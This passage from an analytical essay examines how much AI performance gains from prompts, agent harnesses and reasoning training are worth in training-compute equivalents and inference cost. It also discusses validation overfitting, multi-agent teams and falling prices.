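A search makes progress only if the model correctly identifies why the agent failed. Lee and colleagues tested this by varying what the editing model could read. When it could read only code and scores, the median harness scored 34.6% on the search tasks. Adding written summaries raised this only to 34.9%, but full access to the traces raised it to 50.0%. Yang and colleagues also found that a cheaper editing model allowed more rounds but produced worse harnesses. In the story-question experiment, giving Claude Opus 4.7 more reasoning effort as a builder raised the average result from 71.1% to 85.6%, while the number of validation runs made almost no difference.

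In HarnessOpt-Bench, optimizers that spent more of their actions reading evaluation results gained less, which seems to be evidence against the value of traces. But this is only a correlation, and optimizers may have read more because they were stuck. Also, only 7 of the 180 runs requested full traces. The experiment by Lee and colleagues is better evidence, and it suggests that traces help, although it covers only text classification.

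Even with a good diagnosis, a search needs a reliable way to compare harnesses. Suppose 40 harnesses are equally good, and each has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 validation tasks. Chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of 5 points, and the best of the 40 will score about 61% on average. If a search picks that harness, it will appear to have gained about 11 points, even though the harness is no better than the others. Repeating the runs reduces this error, but it doesn't help if a harness has become too specialised for the validation tasks.

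Both problems can make validation scores too high. In HarnessOpt-Bench, the final test score was below the best validation score in 115 of the 162 runs that had one. A version of GEPA that merges prompts from different candidates lowered Qwen3 8B's test score on IFBench, a test of following instructions, from 36.9% to 28.2%, even though it chose its prompts by validation score. In the story-question experiment, though, validation scores were only about 2 points too high on average.

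A harness that works on new tasks may still not suit a new model. On the three HarnessOpt-Bench tasks with a working starting harness, every final harness lost part of its gain when used with a different model. Yang and colleagues found that fixes often addressed behavior specific to one model, such as Qwen sometimes formatting tool calls incorrectly. They recommend a new search for each small model. Advice about the task seems to transfer better. Prompts that GEPA optimized for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts optimized for GPT-4.1 Mini itself. The mathematics harness from Meta-Harness also helped four models not used in the search.

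All these checks cost money, because testing one edit means running the agent on many tasks. GEPA used most of its task runs to compare candidates and a minority to learn from failures. Park and colleagues reduced the number of runs by testing each edit on a small batch first and using the full development set only if the batch improved. On GAIA2, their search reached 72.3% on the development tasks after about 1,000 runs, while GEPA and Meta-Harness levelled off at 64.6% and 61.5% after about 2,800. The cost of each run depends heavily on the model. At the average costs in the business tasks, $20 buys about 280 runs of the adapted Gemma agent but only 11 of Gemini 3.1 Pro, excluding the cost of the model that writes the edits.

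## How much training compute the gains are worth

Percentage points from different tests can't be compared directly. A harness that lifts one model from 42% to 54% on Terminal-Bench may have achieved more or less than a prompt that lifts another from 10% to 41% on GSM8K. Training compute offers a common unit, because scores usually rise fairly steadily as developers use more of it. Davidson and colleagues define a technique's compute-equivalent gain as the extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement.

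### Working out a compute-equivalent gain

The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the score p of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure the score p* of the same model with the technique.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute a model would need to score p* without the technique.
4. Divide C′ by C.

A result of 5 means the technique raised that score as much as training with five times the compute would have. The comparison strictly requires that the developers used both C and C′ as efficiently as possible, because a poorly trained large model makes extra compute look less useful than it is.

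In Wei and colleagues' experiment on GSM8K, for instance, the PaLM model with 62 billion weights scored 9.6% with plain examples and 29.9% with worked ones, while the model with 540 billion weights scored 17.9% with plain examples. Google trained both models on the same number of tokens, so their training compute is proportional to their size, and the larger one took about 8.7 times as much. Worked examples therefore helped the smaller model more than 8.7 times the compute would have, and Davidson and colleagues estimate that the gain was worth about 9 times the compute.

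That is only a lower limit. Estimating the actual value requires a curve f(C) for the score of a plain model trained with compute C. The gain is then f⁻¹(p*)/C. If we plot the two plain PaLM scores against the logarithm of compute, a straight line through them rises 8.3 points for every factor of 8.7. The worked examples added 20.3 points, which would make the gain 8.7^(20.3/8.3), or about 200. The same experiment can therefore yield "at least 9" or "about 200", but the second figure assumes that the line continues well beyond the largest PaLM model anyone trained.

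### The estimates from 2023

Davidson and colleagues searched published results for cases where a smaller model with a technique beat a larger one without it. They ran no experiments of their own. The table separates the techniques that leave the weights unchanged from those that include fine-tuning.

| Technique | Test | Compute-equivalent gain | Training-free? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | SuperGLUE (language understanding) | more than 26 | Yes |
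| Few-shot prompting | CoQA and PhysicalQA (question answering) | about 2 | Yes |
| Step-by-step examples | GSM8K | about 9 | Yes |
| Step-by-step examples | Joining the last letters of words | more than 67 | Yes |
| LATS agent | HumanEval | more than 10 | Yes |
| A thousand times as many samples | Competitive programming | more than 100 | Yes, but on a fine-tuned system |
| WebGPT | Long answers to everyday questions | about 13 | No |
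| Toolformer | Facts, maths and dates | more than 20 | No |
| Trained verifier | GSM8K | more than 26 | No |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | A range of tests | about 10 | No |
| InstructGPT | Human raters' preferences | more than 3,900 | No |
| InstructGPT | Many standard language tests | none | No |

LATS (Language Agent Tree Search) explores a branching set of possible actions. It tests the code it has written, has the model rate each branch, and returns to the more promising ones. GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with an ordinary few-shot prompt, at roughly 80 times the inference compute. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, so the tenfold difference between them is based on outside estimates of about 2 × 10^24 operations for GPT-3.5 and 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4. The comparison also favours LATS because only LATS could run its code before answering.

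The two groups overlap too much in the table to rank one above the other. Within each group, the test matters more than the technique. Depending on the test, few-shot prompting was worth a factor of 2 or 26 in training compute, and InstructGPT's training was worth a factor of thousands or nothing at all.

Google built Minerva by fine-tuning PaLM on scientific text, then improved its results without further training by taking a vote among sampled answers. Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain, as a multiple of training compute, with and without the vote. Dividing the first estimate by the second gives the training-free part. Voting multiplied the gain by 1.2 on GSM8K, 2.4 on science and maths questions from MMLU, 36 on university coursework and about 700 on MATH. The MATH factor is probably so large because PaLM's score rose so slowly with size that almost any improvement converts into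 an enormous factor. It doesn't show that voting can replace 700 times the training compute, and Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates implausibly high.

### Why the numbers are fragile

Many of the figures come from the model sizes that companies happened to sell or study. Few-shot prompting and the trained verifier both get "more than 26" because OpenAI's GPT-3 came in versions with about 6 and 175 billion weights. The 9 and the 67 are ratios between PaLM's three sizes. A technique that barely beats the larger model gets the same figure as one that beats it easily.

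Several choices make these lower limits less cautious than they sound. When a paper offered more than one valid pair of models for a test, Davidson and colleagues usually kept the pair with the highest ratio. Researchers had also chosen the tests for their own papers, and they are more likely to publish a comparison with a much larger model when their method wins.

PaLM is also a weak baseline. Google trained the largest version on too little text for its size, so going from 62 to 540 billion weights helped less than it should have. Davidson and colleagues therefore repeated the step-by-step prompting estimate on a family of Anthropic models that were probably better trained. At 52 billion weights, the gain fell to between 1.2 and 2 on seven tests. On an eighth, a set of algebra questions, the larger model did worse than the smaller one without step-by-step prompting, so the calculation gave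 a meaningless answer.

It is easy to read too much into this second estimate, because the seven usable tests covered general knowledge, common sense and logic in words, where Sprague and colleagues later found that step-by-step prompting helps little. On the algebra questions, step-by-step prompting raised the score of the model with 175 billion weights by more than 10 points. The drop from 9 to about 1.5 is therefore partly due to better-trained models and partly due to different questions, and the data don't show how much each contributed.

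For agents, the measure can be undefined. A model without a harness can't open a file or run a test, however much compute goes into training it, so C′ doesn't exist. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing two harnesses instead, though they found little data for doing so in 2023.

The rows also can't be multiplied together to get a combined gain. Few-shot prompting, worked examples and LATS would come to 26 × 9 × 10, or more than 2,000, but all three partly fix the same failures, and LATS already uses a prompt with examples. Davidson and colleagues suspected that the combined gain is much lower than the product but had too few studies to check. They also warned that a fivefold gain from a technique is worth less than a fivefold increase in training compute, because a technique often helps with a narrow set of tasks, as a calculator does with arithmetic, while a larger training run tends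 to improve nearly everything.

### OpenAI's post-training against an outsider's harness

A direct experiment avoids some of these problems. In March 2024 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, compared how much OpenAI's post-training had improved GPT-4 with how much METR's own staff could improve it afterwards. The 195 tasks, in 12 groups, included repairing faulty servers, copying a simple web game, running a small machine-learning experiment and answering hard science questions with a browser. Agents could use up to 500,000 tokens per attempt, by which point scores had stopped rising.

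METR first kept a simple harness fixed and changed the model. GPT-4 with no post-training solved 5% of the tasks, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 solved 30% (METR puts the gain at 26 points before rounding). METR then kept the June version and improved the harness by switching to OpenAI's own format for tool calls, adding tools for browsing and editing files, and reworking the prompts. The last version, in which the model proposed eight actions at every step and a reward model picked one, scored 38%.

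That 8-point gain was not statistically significant. Each score has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the true gain could be zero or about twice as large. Some of the gain also required training, because METR made the reward model by fine-tuning GPT-4 on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

The result implies a rough compute-equivalent gain. METR found that OpenAI's post-training had helped about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 in the full harness. If GPT-4 took ten times as much compute as GPT-3.5, as in the LATS estimate, a 26-point gain is equivalent to 10 times the compute and an 8-point gain to 10^(8/26), or about 2 times. The second figure may be a little low, because METR had tuned the harness mainly for GPT-4, which probably widened the gap between the two models.

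The experiment may have overstated the gains from post-training. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, and a better prompt might have brought out much of the capability that OpenAI's post-training did. METR also tried a limited set of techniques and said it expected that substantial improvement was still possible. However, two popular public harnesses, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one, so a more elaborate harness does not necessarily perform better.

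Later results on software repair look similar. Guo and colleagues report that in one harness, SWE-agent with extra tools, the score rose from 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 73.2% with Claude Opus 4. Three harnesses running Opus 4 or 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%, and part of that small spread may come from the difference between the two models. Changing the harness can have a larger effect on other benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 36 points on CORE-Bench from a change of harness, and *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) cites a test on GAIA in which a single model's scores differed by up to 28 points between harnesses.

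### What better training has been worth

Researchers have also measured training methods in this unit. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) divide these methods into two kinds. Compute-independent advances save about the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Compute-dependent advances help large runs but have little effect on small ones, or even make them worse.

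Sanderson and colleagues' main example of a compute-dependent advance is the transformer. In the 2017 paper that introduced it, a transformer trained with 3.3 × 10^18 operations translated English at least as well as an older system trained with 7.7 × 10^19, about 23 times as much. A larger transformer matched a combination of older systems with about a fiftieth of the compute. They therefore estimate the gain at 20 to 50 times. They estimate a gain of about 7 times for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token.

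The team trained its own small models to measure compute-independent advances. Three changes together (a way of stabilising training, a better method of encoding word order and a faster way of computing attention) gave a factor of about 3.5. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, study co-author Josephson (2025) attributes perhaps 99% of the historical gain to compute-dependent advances. That share is a judgement based mostly on other people's papers, since the team's own models had at most about 165 million weights. The study also leaves out prompting, sampling and everything else that happens after training.

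Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured the dependence on scale more carefully. Their unit is loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove falls as a·C^(−α) under an old method and as b·C^(−β) under a new one. The new method then matches the old one with C/f(C) of the compute, where

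f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β).

If the two exponents are equal, f is constant and a single number describes the gain. If the new method improves faster with compute (β > α), the gain grows as compute increases. For example, with α = 0.08 and β = 0.10, every hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 100^0.2, or about 2.5.

Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs (the dominant type of language model before 2017) at a range of small sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly poor loss, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating both trends gives a factor of 77 at 2017 compute levels. At 2023 levels, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, switching to even an early form of transformer would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 352.

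The other large gain that depended on scale came from changing how developers divide compute between model size and training text. Until 2022, many followed a rule that favoured size too strongly. The error hardly mattered in small runs, but correcting it was worth 3.7 times the compute at 2023 levels. Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct a total gain of 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, and these two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. The newer transformer refinements they tested gave nearly the same proportional saving at every size they tried.

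They also tested whether separate gains multiply. In small models, the individual measurements predicted a combined factor of 21.7, but making the changes together gave only 7.9. A test like this was missing for prompts and harnesses, and the result supports the suspicion that multiplying separate estimates exaggerates the combined gain.

The large totals are much less certain than the small-scale measurements. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that the argument extrapolates curves from tiny models across about five orders of magnitude, even though the argument itself is that such slopes can change. It also considers better training data a major cause of progress, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested this by training every combination of model recipes and public text collections from 2019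 to 2025. At 10^19 training operations, better data was worth a 12.0-fold increase in compute and better recipes a 3.7-fold increase. These models were also small, and careful filtering may matter less for larger ones.

The figures for prompting also depend on scale, since worked examples hurt the smallest models and helped the larger ones. An estimate from a 2022 model therefore doesn't apply to a 2026 model, which may gain more from written reasoning but less from a prompt that asks for it.

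The size of a gain also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that as training budgets grow, the advantage of a mixture-of-experts model over an LSTM rises by about 63% a year. Its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of 2, so measured that way there is no progress. Likewise, the gain from a harness can be large compared with a bare model and almost zero compared with last month's harness.

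### Reasoning training, where the two kinds mix

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) applies the same method to the largest recent change in post-training. It fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's non-reasoning models against their training compute, then uses the curve to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much to match o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions. Across three science and mathematics tests and several pairs of models, the estimates range from 1 to 100 times as much, with a central value of about 10. The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than the models they were built from.

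That factor of 10 includes the effects of both reasoning training and writing far more before answering. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet could run with or without extended thinking, which let Epoch AI separate the two effects, on the assumption that the model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. They contributed about equally, or a factor of about 3.2 each on a logarithmic scale. Longer thinking needs no change to the weights, but it still depends on the training that made it useful. The split is also imprecise because the newer model wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older one even with thinking switched off.

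Reasoning brought essentially no benefit on about a tenth of the tests Epoch AI examined, including guessing where a photograph was taken and some creative writing. The gain is therefore broader than most in the 2023 table, but it is still larger on tasks with answers that software can check.

Newer data from OpenAI point the same way but don't give a figure in compute. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the loss of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the difference in scores came from reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that reinforcement learning doesn't affect a base model's loss, so a comparison based on loss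 would miss this improvement.

The scores are probably on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the best models gained about 8 points a year on that index until April 2024 and about 15 a year afterward, a change that roughly coincided with the appearance of reasoning models. If the scores are on this index, the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 would equal nearly three years of progress at the earlier pace. But the speed-up may be narrower than the index suggests. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found it in three of four measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics.

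Pre-training progress has sped up since then. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. No comparable series exists for gains from prompts and harnesses. Any ratio from the older experiments therefore compares training-free gains with training progress from a slower period.

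### Why there is no single ratio

Scores on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific papers, show why it is hard to divide a gain between the model and the harness. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 33% in the older harness, CORE-Agent, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78% in Claude Code, a difference of 45 points. Changing the harness first adds 14 points, and changing the model then adds 31. Changing the model first adds only 9 points, and changing the harness then adds 36. The harness therefore gets 31% of the credit in one order and 80% in the other, based on the same four scores. Each improvement adds more when the other is already in place, and arithmetic can't determine how much of the joint gain belongs to either.

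The ratio of gains from elicitation to gains from training varies even where the two are easier to separate. METR's harness added 8 points, a little under a third of the 26 added by OpenAI's training, and the margin of error on those 8 points included zero. In the software repairs, the spread between harnesses was less than a fifth of the gain from changing models. With reasoning models, longer thinking and the training behind it contributed about equally.

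A more useful comparison converts these gains into time. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute behind notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a technique worth a factor of 10 equals about 20 months of growth in compute. Training also becomes more efficient each year, by a factor that Epoch AI guesses is about 10, with a plausible range of 2 to 50. Counting both, a factor of 10 equals about seven months of progress in training, or between five and thirteen months across that range. A factor of 1.5, typical of step-by-step prompting outside mathematics, equals five or six weeks. These conversions are rough because other methods give very different rates. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, for example, gets its 60× estimate by tracking the model that matches each level of ability with the least training compute.

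The evidence supports rough estimates for single techniques. On a task that suits it, a good training-free technique has improved results about as much as using ten times the training compute, which is also about the gain from the first round of reasoning training. On most other tasks, the gain has been equivalent to multiplying training compute by 1 to 2. Prompting and harnesses could account for a third or a half of all progress only if these factors multiplied across techniques and carried over between tasks, and the experiments so far suggest that they do neither reliably.

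## What the gains cost in inference compute

A prompt that improves a model as much as a tenfold increase in training compute needs no training run, but it can increase the compute used for every answer. Training compute is used once, however many people use the model afterwards, while the extra inference compute is needed again for every question. The total therefore depends on how much compute a technique adds per question and how often people use it.

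### The multiple for each technique

Davidson and colleagues estimated the running cost of each technique in their survey as a multiple of the model's cost without it.

| Technique | Cost per answer, as a multiple | Training-free? |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | 5 to 50 | Yes |
| Step-by-step prompting | 10 | Yes |
| Vote among sampled answers | more than 16 (science) or 64 (maths) | Yes, but on a fine-tuned model |
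| LATS agent | about 80 | Yes |
| Tree of thoughts | 100 | Yes |
| Trained verifier, 100 candidates | 200 | No |
| Toolformer, WebGPT, InstructGPT | 1 | No |

Most of these figures depend mainly on how many tokens the model reads and writes. Few-shot prompting lengthens the input, and step-by-step prompting lengthens the output. In tree of thoughts, the model proposes several possible next steps at each stage, rates them and continues from the best ones. Using the trained verifier takes 200 times as much compute because the system writes 100 solutions and then rates all of them.

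The fine-tuned models in the last row took more compute upfront but use no more per answer. One-time training can therefore replace extra compute on every answer. The 1 for WebGPT is probably too low, since a model that browses the web has to read the pages it opens.

The multiple for step-by-step prompting is also out of date for current models, which reason by default. Users now control the cost mainly through the effort setting, and the returns to higher effort can diminish quickly. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of software specification design, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.447 out of 1 at its maximum setting. At a lower setting it scored 0.274, or 61% of the top score, for $0.47 a task, or 10% of the cost.

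### Exchanging training compute for inference compute

A developer can often reach a given score with a smaller training run and more inference compute, or the reverse. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes a rule of thumb from a 2023 study by Villalobos and Atkinson: one technique can typically cut training compute by a factor of 10 if inference compute rises by somewhat more than that. Their estimates for particular techniques vary widely.

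| Technique | Largest factor in training compute | Matching factor in inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling with a cheap check | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Repeated sampling with an expensive check | 10 | 28 |
| Tree search in game-playing programs | 40 | 40 |
| Training a smaller model on more text | 16 | 5 |

Developers usually make the exchange in the last row in the other direction, using up to 16 times as much training compute to reduce the compute needed for each answer by up to a factor of 5. Repeated sampling with a check that takes little compute, such as a set of software tests, has the widest range, but each tenfold saving in training compute requires a hundredfold increase in inference compute.

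Newer estimates are similar. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* says that multiplying inference compute by 10 often improves performance as much as multiplying pre-training compute by 3 to 10. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared the best models at different levels of training compute. To score 70% on the doctoral-level science questions in GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with about 10^25 needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude (a factor of 25), but the two token counts differ by only 1.2 orders of magnitude (a factor of 14).

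Even a factor of 14 may overstate the difference in inference compute, because a model trained with a tenth of the compute is usually smaller and uses less compute per token. If it is about a third of the size, as the standard rule for dividing training compute implies, 14 times the tokens takes only 4 to 5 times the compute. The groups also contain models of different ages, so some of the gap may come from better training methods.

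Two OpenAI models released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, allow a cleaner comparison. The larger model used nine times as much training compute and scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, an extra token raised the larger model's score about five times as much as the smaller model's. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, the smaller model gained more per token. The rate at which inference compute can substitute for training compute therefore varies by task, even for one pair of models.

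The exchange also has limits. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores stopped rising beyond some number of tokens in every release period examined, although newer models could generally use more tokens before levelling off. Epoch AI puts the usable range at "often a few orders of magnitude". Within that range, the cheapest mix depends on how much people use the model. Suppose multiplying training compute by 10^β saves a factor of 10^α in inference compute. If T is the total spent on training and I the total spent on inference, a small shift towards training adds an amount proportional to βT and saves an amount proportional to αI. The overall bill is lowest when these are equal:

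βT = αI.

If using ten times as much compute for training cuts the compute needed for inference to a tenth, and vice versa, a developer should use the same amount for each. Epoch AI gives the example of a developer that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. Training with 10 units would reduce inference to 10, so the same service would take 20 units in total instead of 101.

Developers seem to be moving in this direction. According to Ruiloba Portilla, models have been shrinking by about 42% a year relative to the size that would make best use of their training compute. These smaller models need more training text to reach the same quality, but they take less compute to run.

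### When a larger training run is cheaper

The same reasoning gives a break-even point for a single prompt. Let C be the cost of training the original model and f the cost of one plain answer. A prompt multiplies the cost of an answer by m and raises the score as much as training with g times the compute would. For N answers, the original model with the prompt costs

C + N·m·f.

The alternative is to train a new model with compute gC and ask it for plain answers. Under the standard rule, developers divide extra training compute evenly between a larger model and more text, so the new model is √g times as large and each answer costs √g times as much. The total is

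gC + N·√g·f.

The two totals are equal when

N = (g − 1)C / ((m − √g)f).

For step-by-step examples on GSM8K, g is about 9 and m about 10. Suppose the developer trained the original model on 10^13 tokens and a plain answer takes 1,000 tokens. Training on a token takes about three times as much compute as processing it in use, because training also works backwards through the network to adjust the weights. C/f is then 3 × 10^13 / 1,000, or 3 × 10^10, and N is about 34 billion answers. With fewer answers than that, the prompt takes less compute overall.

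| Technique | g | m | Break-even, in answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step examples on GSM8K | 9 | 10 | 34 billion |
| Step-by-step prompting, mostly outside mathematics | 1.5 | 10 | 1.7 billion |
| LATS on HumanEval | 10 | 80 | 3.5 billion |

A single user could not ask enough questions to reach these break-even points. Even a company that asks a million questions with the GSM8K prompt uses only as much extra compute as 9 million plain answers, while the larger training run would use as much as 240 billion. A major developer could reach both points fairly quickly. In early 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was generating about 100 billion tokens a day. At 1,000 tokens per answer, that is 100 million answers a day, which would reach the first break-even point in about 11 months and the second in 17 days. If m is smaller than √g, there is no break-even point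 and the prompt always uses less compute.

The calculation favours the prompt by assuming that it is worth the same factor on every question, when its benefit is narrower than that of a larger training run. On the other hand, C covers only the final training run, and including the earlier experiments would raise N. The formula also treats the two options as alternatives, although most developers would train the larger model and use the prompt with it.

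### What is left when budgets are equal

If a method calls the model 20 times, part of its gain may come from the extra calls, so a fair test gives a simpler method the same budget. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) compared several elaborate methods with a vote among sampled answers, using a budget of 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question. One of the elaborate methods was multi-agent debate, in which six copies of the model answered and then revised their answers over two more rounds after reading each other's. Another was Reflexion, in which the model could make up to ten attempts, writing a note after each failure about what had gone wrong.

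Voting usually beat both methods on four of the five question sets and did about as well on the fifth, HotpotQA. As the budget grew, voting kept improving but debate levelled off. The researchers suggest that debate makes the answers too similar. They found that the answers became less varied from round to round as the copies read one another's work, so a shared mistake could spread. Each round of debate also takes more compute than the last, because each copy has to read a longer conversation.

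The one clear exception was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4 did far better with tree of thoughts than with voting, which stopped improving early, but GPT-3.5 did worse with tree of thoughts than with voting. Tree of thoughts depends on the model's ability to tell which partial solutions are promising, and GPT-3.5 probably couldn't.

On programming problems, the plain method can be simpler still, because software tests show whether an answer works. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) compared three published agents with simple retry strategies on HumanEval. One strategy, called warming, allowed up to five attempts and raised the temperature slightly after each failure. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from the best agent's. One of the agents, LATS, cost more than 50 times as much as warming, and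 the other two cost over 50% more. Another simple strategy started with a small, cheap model and moved to a more expensive one only if the answer failed a test.

Much of the compute-equivalent gain of more than 10 for LATS probably came from running the code and trying again, which a user can do for a small fraction of the cost of LATS. Kapoor and colleagues caution that HumanEval problems are short, and that planning and reflection may be more useful on harder work such as repairing real software.

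### Agents in teams

Agent teams raise the same problem on a larger scale. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its multi-agent research system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributes much of the apparent advantage of such systems to the extra compute.

Tran and Kiela gave a single agent and five kinds of agent team the same limit on reasoning tokens. Answering the questions required combining several facts, and the agents had no tools. The table averages the results over four models and two sets of questions.

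| Limit on reasoning tokens | One agent | Best team design |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.3% |

The teams had a clear advantage only at the smallest token limit, which left almost no room for reasoning. At the largest limits, the design hardly mattered. Raising the limit from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens improved the single agent's score by less than one point.

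Tran and Kiela also offer a theoretical explanation. The messages that one member of a team passes to the next are computed from the context a single agent can see, so they can't contain more information about the right answer than that context does. An ideal reader of the full context would therefore make no more errors than an ideal reader of the messages. Real models are not ideal readers, and a good summary may help a model that would get lost in the full text. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the context with random tokens, a team working in sequence clearly beat the single agent.

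Whether a team of agents outperforms a single agent also depends on the task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team design, with the same maximum number of steps for teams and single agents. On financial analysis, the average score rose from 34.9% for one agent to 63.1% for a team with a coordinator, whose members could research different aspects of a company at the same time. On PlanCraft, which involves crafting objects in Minecraft, one agent scored 56.8% and the teams scored between 17.0% and 34.6%. A single agent could make a stone wall in three steps: look up the recipe, place the materials and craft the wall. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although neither job needed a separate agent.

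By Kim and colleagues' measure, coordination increased the workload by 58% to 515% over a single agent's. Giving the teams and the single agent the same maximum number of steps doesn't guarantee that they used the same number of tokens, so the teams' gain on financial analysis may still come partly from extra compute.

They also found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested this rule on simulated customer service. Their team consisted of a coordinator, an agent that used the company's database and an adviser on company policy. They limited the tokens the team could write, based on how many the single agent used. The team scored 28 points lower than the single agent on average, and 13 and 22 points lower even in the two cases where the rule predicted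 a benefit. When the limit was removed in those two cases, the team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens.

The 28 points probably exaggerate the disadvantage of teams in general. The coordinator never saw the descriptions of the database tools, and about three quarters of its orders to change a record were not carried out exactly as written. Yang and Shi had planned to fix this and repeat the experiment, but did not run the full repeat. However, the comparison also favored the team in one way, because the token limit covered only written tokens. The team's repeated reading of prompts and histories did not count toward it. In a pilot, the single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote.

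Total token use can rise even when use per agent falls. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that teams of agents building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent with about eight agents, but total use kept rising as the team grew. Larger teams may still save the user time, since agents working in parallel can finish a divisible job sooner.

### The researcher's bill

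Finding a good prompt or harness also takes inference compute, because researchers have to run each candidate many times to tell a real improvement from luck. Suppose two harnesses each solve about half of their tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d between their success rates, at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 4/d² runs of each. A difference of 10 percentage points takes about 400 runs of each, and a difference of 5 points takes about 1,600. Running both harnesses on the same tasks reduces these numbers somewhat.

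With the largest Llama 3.1 model and a million tokens per run, the 3,200 runs needed to detect a 5-point difference would take about 7,200 chip-hours at a tenth of the chip's peak speed. At $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, they would cost $11,000 to $22,000. The comparison would cost thousands of times more than quickly trying a prompt on 50 short tasks, but it would use only about 0.02% of the compute used to train the model. Testing 40 candidate harnesses this thoroughly would use about half a percent of it.

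The compute these methods require limits what researchers can establish. Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks per combination on the two benchmarks for software and command-line work, because the runs were expensive. Each score therefore has a margin of error of about 20 points. Yang and Shi ran about 7,950 simulated conversations and still couldn't determine whether teams help less as models improve.

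Searching for better prompts can pay for itself if it also makes the agent cheaper to run. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish the fixed cost of designing an agent from the variable cost of each use. They searched for HotpotQA prompts that were both accurate and short. Compared with a standard prompt optimizer, this cut the running cost by 53% for GPT-3.5 and 41% for Llama-3-70B at similar accuracy. The savings covered the extra cost of the search after 1,350 tasks. A small company could run that many tasks, whereas it takes billions of answers to justify a larger training run.

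### Falling prices

One could reply that these costs won't last. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks and finds that it fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question. If prices keep falling 13-fold a year, a technique that makes answers 10 times as expensive will cost no more in 11 months than a plain answer does today. For LATS, which makes answers 80 times as expensive, this would take about 21 months.

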